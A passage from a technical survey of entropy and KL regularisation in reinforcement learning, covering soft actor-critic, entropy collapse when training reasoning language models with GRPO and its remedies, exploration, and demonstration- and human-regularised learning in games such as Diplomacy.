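3. A gradient step moves the critic's estimate Q(s,a) towards y. The Q̄ in the target is a slowly moving average of the critic, which keeps the target from jumping with every update.
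4. A gradient step on the actor raises the average of Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s) over the actor's own actions. This reduces the reverse KL divergence from the actor to the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α), which is the optimum for an entropy bonus.
5. A last gradient step adjusts α.

For example, suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, Q̄ = 10 and α = 0.2, and the actor chose a′ with probability density 0.25. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × (10 + 0.2 × 1.39) ≈ 11.17, compared with 10.9 without the bonus. Old transitions remain useful because they record how the environment responded to an action, whichever policy chose it. Only the next action has to come from the current actor. Methods that need new data for nearly every update use far more experience. Murphy's version of the algorithm has several critics and uses their average to update the actor.

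The appropriate α depends on the scale of the reward, so step 5 adjusts it during training. The designer chooses a target entropy H̄, and the program minimises the average of −α(log π(a|s) + H̄) with respect to α. The slope of this loss is the actor's entropy minus the target, so α falls when the actor is more random than intended and rises when it is less random. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) states the underlying problem as maximising total reward subject to an average entropy of at least H̄ at each step. α is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, just as β is for a KL budget.

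Haarnoja and colleagues report that adjusting α automatically largely removed the need to tune it for each task. They trained a four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects, and on benchmarks their method performed similarly across random seeds. Users still have to choose the target entropy and the starting value of α, and the starting value matters.

### Penalties towards a moving reference

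Many algorithms penalise or limit the new policy's divergence from the previous one. In the long run, this has quite a different effect from a KL penalty towards a demonstrator, although the two look similar.

The simplest case is mirror descent. Each update applies the one-step formula with the current policy as the reference, so it multiplies every action's probability by exp(r(a)/β) and then rescales. After k updates, the policy is proportional to π0(a) exp(k r(a)/β), where π0 is the starting policy. This is the optimal policy for the fixed reference π0 with a weight of β/k, which shrinks towards zero as training continues.

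The earlier demonstrator picks the third and best of three actions only 5% of the time. With β = 1, a single update gives the three actions probabilities of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. Five updates give 0.06, 0.27 and 0.66, the same policy as a fixed reference with β = 0.2. After 20 updates, the third action has a probability of 99.98%. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the optimum stays at 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 however long training lasts. The moving reference slows convergence but doesn't change the final policy, except that tied actions keep their starting proportions and actions with probability zero stay at zero.

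Small updates keep the new policy where the estimates of Q are good. These estimates come from data that a recent policy collected, and they are least reliable for behaviour that this policy rarely showed.

Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO) sets a hard limit on each update. *Maximum Entropy Softmax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation* (Choe and Kim, 2025) gives this limit as a small upper bound δ on the average of KL(π_old‖π). The mirror-descent update above corresponds instead to a penalty on KL(π‖π_old), but the two divergences are nearly equal for small policy changes.

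In its basic form, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. It does this without computing a divergence. With ε = 0.2, if an action did well and had an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain.

A designer can use both kinds of reference at once. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, used PPO to steady training and a separate KL penalty to keep the language model close to its original version. Only the KL penalty changes the optimum. Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, cite mirror-descent theory that treats divergence from the previous policy and entropy regularisation together and suggests that combining them could speed up convergence.

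### When longer episodes earn more entropy

When there is only one decision to make, adding a constant to every reward does not affect it. But if the policy can influence how long an episode lasts, the agent collects the constant again at each extra step. An entropy bonus can act like this constant, because the agent receives it at every step until the episode ends.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows that the entropy bonus can reward an agent for never finishing its task. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor of five positions, loses 0.05 at each step and ends the episode by reaching the right end. At the start of training its entropy is about 0.69, so with α = 0.2 the bonus is about 0.14 per step. This leaves a net gain of about 0.09 for every step the agent stays in the corridor. Soft actor-critic with a fixed α hardly made any progress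 on this trivial task. With automatic adjustment of α, it succeeded only after α had fallen far enough for the bonus to drop below the step penalty.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 points for falling. After about a million steps of training, the robot started doing the splits. In that position it neither advanced nor fell, so the episode ran to its time limit and the entropy bonus kept accumulating. The bonus had shrunk considerably by 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still struggling to recover at 2 million.

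With continuous actions, the distortion can also favour ending an episode early, because entropy is negative when the policy concentrates on a narrow range of actions. A KL penalty is never negative, so it cannot reward an agent for prolonging an episode, but it can likewise make ending one early attractive.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the bonus, so that a typical step gets no extra reward. The other removes the bonus from the critic's targets and keeps it only in the actor's update. Both did better than the original on the ordinary walking task, and removing the bonus worked best on a version with obstacles. Across a larger set of control tasks, removal performed as well as the full method or better. Its drawback in principle is that the critic no longer counts future entropy, so in the two-branch task the policy would choose each branch with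 equal probability at the first step.

Choe and Kim's 2025 method keeps future entropy but estimates it separately from reward. One output of the critic network predicts future reward, another predicts future entropy, and the policy update adds the two estimates with a weight on entropy. Each estimate has its own discount rate. With an entropy discount rate of 0.99, an agent that never ends the episode can collect up to 100 steps' worth of entropy, compared with 10 at a rate of 0.9.

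The experiment compared the methods in a small grid where the shortest path to the goal takes 10 steps, with a reward discount rate of 0.99 throughout. The table gives the average number of steps the trained policies took.

| Entropy weight | Reward and entropy in one estimate | Separate estimates, entropy discount 0.99 | Separate estimates, entropy discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
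| 0.003 | 147.6 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.004 | 205.6 | 252.2 | 11.8 |

The first two methods have the same objective, so the difference between them at a weight of 0.003 comes from how they estimate it. Better estimation did not help at 0.004, where the objective still rewarded wandering. The lower discount rate solved that problem by changing the objective.

On unseen levels of 16 video games, the method scored 0.54 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.42 for PPO with an ordinary entropy bonus. The confidence intervals overlap slightly. Choe and Kim tuned the settings on three of the games, and two of these, *BigFish* and *Dodgeball*, showed some of the largest gains. The result is encouraging, but a test on games not used for tuning would be more convincing.

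### How much data regularised learning needs

A learner usually has to estimate how the environment works from samples. Liu studies one that can ask a simulator for a random next state after any action in any state, and that already knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Let K be the number of state-action pairs. Up to logarithmic factors, finding a policy within ε of the best regularised score takes on the order of

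K H³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

samples, plus a smaller fixed amount. A simple method achieves this: sample every pair equally often, estimate the transition probabilities from the counts, and solve the soft Bellman equations as if the estimates were exact. Liu also proves that no method can do better unless ε is fairly large, even if it chooses each sample in light of the previous ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about KH³/ε² samples, so halving the error quadruples the number required. With regularisation and ε below β, halving the error only doubles that number. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, regularisation reduces the samples needed by a factor of 100. Earlier guarantees with this faster rate grew with H⁵, and Liu's proof shows that the extra dependence on H came from the earlier analysis. The bound is the same for every reference policy that allows all actions, so it doesn't reflect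 any reduction in samples from good demonstrations.

The faster rate comes from the curvature of the regularised objective. If two actions are equally good, the reference policy chooses them with equal probability and β = 1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between their Q values lowers the objective by about 0.00125. An error of 0.01 lowers it by about a hundredth as much. The loss shrinks with the square of the error because a small error moves the probabilities only slightly from the objective's smooth peak. Without regularisation, a small error can switch the policy entirely to the worse of two actions, and the loss can be as large as the error.

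These savings do not apply when the goal is to maximise plain reward. With a uniform reference, the regularised optimum can earn up to βH log n less than the maximum reward, where n is the number of actions. Guaranteeing a reward within ε of the maximum therefore requires a β of around ε/(H log n). With H = 10, four actions and ε = 0.1, β is about 0.007, well below ε, and the formula returns to KH³/ε². If β is very large, copying the reference is nearly optimal for the regularised problem, and the learner needs no data.

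*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* finds the same split for repeated single decisions. Its algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, then applies the one-step formula. Over T rounds with K actions, the total regularised shortfall grows only as a power of log T if β is above roughly √(K/T). For smaller β, it grows as √(KT), as in the unregularised problem.

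As the three-action example showed, a policy with no regularised shortfall can still lose plain reward in every round, so its total loss of plain reward can grow in proportion to T. Methods that aim to maximise plain reward and use a KL penalty only to steady their updates still need on the order of 1/ε² samples.

Both analyses also assume a small, finite problem in which the learner can estimate each quantity separately. Hong and colleagues consider learners whose models are too simple to represent the true rewards or values, as is likely in any large application. Their bounds contain an extra term for the model's error, and their algorithm must be given an upper limit on that error in advance. For tasks with several steps, they also have to assume that the algorithm's measure of uncertainty is reliable.

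## Entropy as exploration: what random choice reaches and what it misses

Liu's learner could query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. Most learners have no such simulator, so they have to reach a state before they can learn anything about it. Engineers often add a bonus for action entropy to make the policy explore. Exploring can mean choosing varied actions or visiting varied states, and the bonus directly encourages only the first.

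### A corridor of twenty steps

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20, and has 20 steps to reach cell 20. In each cell it chooses between two levers. One moves it to the next cell and the other sends it back to cell 0, and the correct lever differs from cell to cell. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching cell 20 and nothing otherwise.

Flipping a coin at every step maximises action entropy, but it succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, about once in a million attempts, because the agent has to choose correctly 20 times in a row. The agent spends 89% of its time in the first three cells.

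An entropy bonus cannot improve on the coin flip, which already maximises it, but it does help a policy that has drifted towards the wrong levers. If such a policy chooses correctly only 10% of the time at each step, it reaches the end on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) makes the general point that when the choices at different steps are independent, a path that needs m unusual actions, each with probability p, has a probability of at most pᵐ. More randomness may therefore be enough to reach a reward two or three unusual actions away, but not one 20 away.

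The usual training methods can't make up for this. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than average. After 1,000 coin-flip attempts, the agent has a 99.9% chance of never having seen the reward, in which case it has no evidence about which levers are correct. *PC-PG* (2020) notes that gradients often vanish in this way when rewards are sparse and the policy doesn't cover enough states.

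A large entropy weight α can make the optimal policy rarely reach the reward. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences of levers, and at the regularised optimum the correct one is exp(1/α) times as likely as each of the others. The optimal policy therefore reaches the end 99.8% of the time with α = 0.05, but only 2% of the time with α = 0.1.

### Planning towards rarely visited states

The alternative is to maximise the entropy of the states that the agent visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, study the objective

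H(d_π) = −Σ d_π(s) log d_π(s),

where d_π is the policy's occupancy measure over states. It is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. In the corridor, a policy that always chooses the correct lever visits each cell once per attempt. Without discounting, its state entropy is log 21 ≈ 3.04, the maximum, although its action entropy is zero. The coin flip has a state entropy of only about 1.32.

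Their algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
3. Give each state an artificial reward, roughly −log d(s), which is larger for states that the collection rarely visits.
4. Find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
5. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight, scale down the other weights, and return to step 2.

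To use the collection, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of an attempt and follows it throughout. This helps it get far from the start, and also avoids a problem with averaging the policies' action probabilities. State entropy is not concave in the policy, so averaging the action probabilities of two good policies can give a worse one. But it is concave in the occupancy measure, and picking a whole policy at random averages the occupancy measures exactly.

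Step 4 is the difficult part because a planner must know or learn how to reach the rare states. In the corridor, a learner can return to the furthest cell it knows and try a lever there. If that lever is wrong, the other must be correct, so each failed attempt identifies at least one correct lever. The learner therefore reaches the end within 21 attempts.

Hazan and colleagues prove that for smooth objectives, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best score doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth for states with very low probability, so they use a smoothed version, for which the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. For 21 states and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 4.8 million rounds. The proof shows that the method works in principle but gives little indication of how fast it would be in practice.

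A designer can also reward variety in both actions and states. Grytskyy and colleagues use an objective with separate bonuses for rare actions and rare states. They prove that it is concave in the joint distribution of states and actions, and that exactly one distribution is optimal when both bonuses have positive weights. In the corridor, raising the weight on rare states relative to that on rare actions moves the optimum away from the coin flip and towards always advancing.

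State entropy is difficult to use as an objective because the learner has to estimate how often it visits each state, and these frequencies change whenever the policy does. In the lecture *Maximum Entropy RL and Policy Gradients*, Bolland (2026) adds that the objective mostly encourages exploration in the first steps of an attempt, and that it counts states the agent has already passed. Bolland proposes rewarding variety among future states instead. Covering many states is also wasteful if most are irrelevant to the task, and it can be dangerous if some are harmful.

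### Entropy as a way of smoothing the problem

A competing account holds that entropy helps even when the learner has nothing left to discover. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) put an agent in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid, with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated the exact gradient from the rules of the grid, so learning didn't depend on what the agent happened to find. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of the starting policies still led to the smaller reward, but none did when the researchers added a bonus that faded during training.

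The cause was the shape of the objective. A policy that nearly always heads for the smaller reward lies in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the objective. A valley of worse policies separates it from the better solution. Adding entropy tilts the flat region, so that many small changes become improvements.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots with different amounts of random noise in their actions, then tested the resulting policies without noise. For a hopping robot and a walking robot, the noisier policies ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of the least noisy ones and could be trained with larger learning rates. For a running robot, the noise made little difference to the final reward. These experiments are weaker evidence for smoothing than the grid experiment, because a noisier robot also encounters more states. Each setting had only five runs, and the researchers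 rely only on the qualitative trend.

Bolland compares the two kinds of entropy using the example of a car that has to reach the lowest point of a valley. With a small bonus of either kind, the objective has two peaks, with returns of roughly 72 and 62, so a learner can get stuck on the lower one. At a weight of 0.1, a state-entropy bonus leaves a single peak with a return of 71.7, while an action-entropy bonus leaves both peaks. Raising the action-entropy weight to 0.5 merges them, but the remaining peak has a return of only 64.1. The example includes only three weights for each bonus, and one between 0.1 and 0.5 might do better.

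Even with smoothing, the agent still needs to visit useful states. In the corridor, exact gradient ascent starting from the coin-flip policy would eventually succeed, because choosing any correct lever more often raises the chance of reaching the end. But the slope for each lever is only about 5 in 10 million, far too small to detect from a reasonable number of attempts. A convergence result that Bolland cites also depends on training data that covers the states an optimal policy visits.

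### Why reasoning models lose entropy

In a language model, choosing varied actions is almost the same as reaching varied states, because the state is the text so far and each different token produces a different text. But the probabilities of successive steps still multiply, as in the corridor, so a proof that needs several unlikely steps in a row almost never appears among the model's attempts, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces.

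Developers typically train a model on mathematics by having it write several answers to each problem and using a program to mark them right or wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one.

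This process often causes entropy collapse. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.325. If the common answer is correct, a policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 raises its probability to 0.915, and the entropy falls to 0.291. If the rare answer is correct, the same update raises the entropy to 0.362. Both updates use the reward minus its average, without dividing by the standard deviation. Entropy therefore falls when the model is mostly right about which answers are good, as a well-trained model usually is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same pattern for whole responses.

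Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive an approximate formula for the change in entropy after an update with step size η:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a) A(a)),

where A(a) is the advantage and the covariance is over the policy's own actions. In their experiment, the covariance was largest early in training and stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's confident answers were more often correct.

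They derived the formula to explain the collapse they had seen when training 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Those runs had no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. For each model, they could fit the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H with

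R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. At any earlier point, the remaining gain is a(exp(H) − 1). With a = 0.2, for instance, a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.05 has only about 1 percentage point left to gain.

The curve fits more than 200 data points with just two coefficients, but that is not very surprising because both quantities change quickly and then level off. Its predictions are more impressive. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with average errors of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. However, they acknowledge that other models and training data have shown different patterns. The law also describes runs in which nobody intervened, so it can't establish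 that keeping entropy high would raise the ceiling.

Some of the collapse comes from PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses. Clipping makes it hard for rare tokens to become common, because the usual upper limit of a 20% increase is tiny when the probability is already small. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it even when rewards are random. A common adjustment, clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%.

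Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding can contribute to entropy collapse. Standard training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format, which makes the measured probability ratios slightly too large on average, so rare tokens reach the upper clipping limit too soon. On a benchmark where an AI agent operates simulated apps, more precise arithmetic made entropy rise instead of collapse, with an algorithm that already used clip-higher. Some reported collapses may therefore be due to rounding.

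### Remedies based on covariance, and later tests

The covariance is very uneven across tokens. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, Cui and colleagues measured an average of 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. They proposed two ways to limit the effect of these few tokens on training. Clip-Cov randomly selects high-covariance tokens, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. For the tokens with the highest covariance, KL-Cov penalises the model for moving away from the policy that generated the answers.

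Averaged over seven mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% with GRPO, 38.8% with clip-higher, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The gains over GRPO were larger for a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

Later results are mixed. Jia and colleagues compared KL-Cov and Clip-Cov with DAPO, a version of GRPO that includes clip-higher. On Qwen3-8B, DAPO averaged 61.9%, KL-Cov 61.1% and Clip-Cov 58.0%. On a smaller Llama model, KL-Cov came first with 25.1%, followed by DAPO with 24.0% and Clip-Cov with 23.3%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on training runs, still recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus. But it describes one run in which Clip-Cov only delayed a collapse, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful learning.

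Jia and colleagues propose reward budgeting, a remedy that does not adjust entropy. It gives each problem a total reward of 1, divided equally among the correct answers. If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage exceeds that of the wrong answers by 1. If seven are correct, the gap is only 1/7. With GRPO, the gap is about 3.0 in both cases, so the algorithm favours correct answers as strongly on a nearly solved problem as on one that the model almost always gets wrong.

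For right-or-wrong rewards and eight answers, the expected update (before clipping) maximises

Σ (1 − (1 − x)ᵐ)/m, with m running from 1 to 7,

where x is the chance of a correct answer. Each term contains the chance of at least one success in m attempts. A small improvement on a problem that the model almost never solves therefore counts seven times as much as the same improvement on one that it almost always solves.

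Adding reward budgeting to six algorithms raised their average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 on the Llama model. Entropy was usually lower with reward budgeting than without it. Some of the tests are small (a 10-point gain on an AIME competition is three more problems solved), but the improvement across all six algorithms on both models is good evidence that better results don't require higher entropy.

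### Does a plain entropy bonus help?

Cui and colleagues tried adding an ordinary entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty towards the original model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

Jia and colleagues tested whether a temporary entropy bonus has a lasting benefit. They added the bonus to either the objective or the reward for the first 500 steps of training, then trained for another 500 without it. Both versions raised entropy at first, but neither led to higher final accuracy than the run without a bonus. This is evidence against the idea that early variety lets a model escape its plateau, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a bonus that stays in place.

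*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results using a bonus with an adjustable weight. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a target, and its weight grows while entropy remains below that target. With the target set to the model's entropy before training, accuracy on a competition test kept rising while entropy fluctuated around its original level. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy, contrary to a simple reading of the fitted law.

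The table shows some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics tests. The third column is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and the last is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training method | Entropy | Single attempt (%) | Within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
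| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Leaving out random positive-advantage tokens | 0.06 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Higher advantage for uncertain tokens | 0.02 | 45.5 | 71.0 |

Single-attempt accuracy has no clear relationship with entropy here. The number of problems solved within 64 attempts tends to rise with entropy, as one would expect if entropy preserves different ways of solving a problem. The differences are modest and don't carry over to every task. On a programming test, the model with the higher entropy target scored 6.3% on a single attempt, compared with 12.4% for GRPO.

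Leaving random tokens with positive advantages out of training worked about as well as Clip-Cov when models were scored on a single attempt, so selecting tokens by covariance may matter less than its inventors supposed. Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages in general drive the collapse in entropy. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, compared with 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

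The last method in the table, from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), adds a term to the advantage of tokens that the model chose when it was uncertain. Unlike an entropy bonus, this term rewards the chosen token rather than the uncertainty itself. Entropy ended slightly lower than with GRPO.

Petrenko and colleagues also favour an adjustable weight. Their method, REPO, raises the advantage of rare tokens and lowers that of common ones, and does so more strongly when entropy is below its starting level. One version is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and an approximation that needs less computation outperformed GRPO on mathematics and the simulated apps. But their best result on the apps came from an algorithm with no entropy control, which updated the model only once on each batch of new attempts. Repeated updates on the same attempts worsen the collapse in entropy, so avoiding them removes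 much of the need for a bonus. Avoiding them also slows training, because the model has to generate new attempts before every update.

The case for preserving entropy is stronger when training continues on a different task. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then on the simulated apps, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. In both cases, models trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models trained with REPO still had plenty of entropy and learned it much better. When only correctness is rewarded, a model may score well on the first task with a single answer per problem, but this leaves it few alternatives to try on the second.

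## Learning from demonstrations and reward together

A learner choosing actions at random almost never reaches a reward twenty correct steps away, but a few recordings of someone reaching it can guide the learner there. The standard method first fits a policy to the recordings by behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning then maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the cloned policy, which stays fixed as the reference.

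Suppose eight demonstrators each walk straight through the 20-step corridor. One way to clone them is to count how often they chose each lever in each cell, add one to every count and divide by the total. The clone picks the correct lever with probability (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9, so it reaches the end in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of its attempts, compared with one in a million for the coin flip. The learner therefore reaches the reward after about eight attempts and can start strengthening the actions that led to it. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy regularised towards the clone reaches the end 99.97% of the time, compared with 2% for an entropy bonus of the same weight.

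Cloning alone is often not enough, because mistakes accumulate. The clone in the corridor is right 90% of the time at each step but fails in 88% of its attempts. A wrong lever at least sends it back to a cell that the recordings cover. Suppose instead that a cloned driver makes a mistake on 1% of steps and can't get back on the road, because the demonstrators never left it. Over 100 steps, the driver spends an average of 37 off the road, compared with one for a driver who recovers immediately. Reinforcement learning can correct this because it trains on the states that the learner reaches.

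### How demonstrations reduce the number of attempts

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a guarantee for this recipe, in which doubling the number of demonstrations halves the number of episodes the learner needs. The proof rests on the inequality

V* − V(π) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + β KL(π_E‖π0).

Here V* is the highest possible expected reward, V(π) is the trained policy's expected reward, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator's expected reward is within ε_E of V*, and training stops within ε_RL of the best regularised score. The KL term is the divergence summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

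The inequality holds because the demonstrator's policy is a candidate in the regularised problem. The demonstrator's score is its reward minus β KL(π_E‖π0), and the trained policy's score is at most ε_RL lower. The trained policy's reward is at least its score, because the penalty is never negative.

Behaviour cloning maximises the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions, which is the same as minimising an estimate of the KL term, KL(π_E‖π0). In the corridor with eight demonstrations, this term is 20 log(1/0.9) ≈ 2.1 nats. With β = 0.1 and perfect training, the inequality therefore allows a loss of up to 0.21, but the actual loss is about 0.0003.

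With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N demonstrations, the KL term is at most on the order of SAH/N, ignoring logarithms. More demonstrations therefore allow a larger β for the same loss of reward. A larger β also speeds up learning because it makes the objective more curved, as in Liu's analysis. The algorithm in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* needs on the order of H⁵S²A/(βε) episodes to get within ε of the best regularised score. Setting β in proportion to εN/(SAH) turns this into

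H⁶S³A² / (N ε²).

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is within ε/2 of optimal and that the demonstrations are independent, complete episodes from one fixed policy. It covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and a second version covers tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The learner must also explore by seeking out actions whose values are still uncertain. For the corridor with eight demonstrations and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 30 trillion episodes, although the clone finds the reward within about eight attempts. The bound is useful for judging the effect of extra demonstrations, but not for predicting training time.

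The second stage is sometimes unnecessary. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a policy cloned from on the order of H²SA/ε demonstrations earns within about ε of the demonstrator's reward. Using reward helps more when demonstrations are scarce, or when the demonstrator is inconsistent and makes mistakes.

### Search that stays close to human play

Clones of chess players predict their moves well but tend to play worse than the players themselves. People look ahead before they move, and a clone only reacts to the position on the board. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore let clones look ahead too, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method simulates one line of play at a time, and in each position it follows the move with the highest value of

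Q(s,a) + c π0(a|s) √N(s) / (n(s,a) + 1).

Q(s,a) is the estimated result of the move, π0 is the clone, N(s) is the number of simulations through the position, and n(s,a) is the number that tried this move. The program then chooses each move with a probability equal to its share of the simulations. Earlier work showed that these shares approximately maximise Q minus a penalty on the forward KL, KL(π0‖π). For a fixed number of simulations, a larger c makes the penalty heavier.

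The chess clones came from Maia, an existing project that had trained a separate model for each of several rating levels on games from the website Lichess. For Go, the researchers trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each program's top-ranked move matched the human's, with 50 simulations per move.

| Players | Clone alone (%) | With search, best c (%) | With search, c = 0.5 (%) |
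|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains in accuracy are small but well outside the margin of error of about 0.1 points. In chess, they are larger for stronger players, as one would expect if stronger players plan further ahead. When the penalty is too light, search predicts human play less accurately than the clone does.

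The gain in strength is much larger. With search, the programs won more than 85% of their games against the clone alone and also predicted people better. Both sides sampled moves from their policies, so the clone sometimes played moves to which it gave low probability, which makes it a fairly weak opponent. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people.

### Diplomacy, where other players matter

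In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write down orders for their armies and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to do well. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves.

Tree search doesn't work when all players move at once. Jacob and colleagues instead had the program repeatedly simulate all seven players' choices for the current turn. Each simulated player applies the formula for a single decision with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but replaces the reward with the average result of its orders against the other players' choices so far. The entropy weight α shrinks towards zero as the simulations continue, while the KL weight β stays fixed.

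With β = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone did. Against six copies of the clone, it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone itself would. With β = 0.001, it beat unregularised search by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction accuracy. A light penalty can therefore make play both stronger and more human. Unregularised search assumes that the other players will also search without a penalty, which is a poor prediction when they play like people.

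*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Diplodocus, an agent that allows for differences between players. In each round of simulation, it draws a KL weight for every player from a list ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. Low weights represent players who calculate carefully, and high weights those who follow habit. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with a weight of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to vary its openings. It trained by playing against itself, with the clone of human players as a fixed reference throughout.

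They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, none of whom knew which player was the program. An average player would score 1/7, or about 14%.

| Program | How it trained | Average score (%) | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27 ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with KL weights of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26 ± 4 | 3 |
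| BRBot | Maximising reward against copies of the clone | 23 ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13 ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks are out of the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. Human data clearly helps. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but only average in games with people. The evidence for varying the KL weight is weaker, because BRBot's score is within the margin of error of both versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a larger test among programs, in which Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%. But five of the eight other programs in that test used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, so Diplodocus's assumptions about them were unusually accurate.

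Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but one called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak.

The KL penalty was still necessary when the agent started as a copy of the clone. Without it, the agent moved further from human play as self-play training went on, and it scored only 15% in the test among programs.

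### Clones that are too confident

In a cell that no demonstrator visited, the clone built by counting picks each lever with probability (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 0.5. The KL penalty there acts as an entropy bonus, so the learner explores where the demonstrations offer no guidance. Neural network clones, the usual choice for robots, often strongly favour one action in such unvisited states.

A robot's clone typically outputs a mean μ0 and a standard deviation σ0 for each motor command, which define a bell curve. If the trained policy is also a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for one command is β times

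KL(π‖π0) = log(σ0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ0)²)/(2σ0²) − 1/2.

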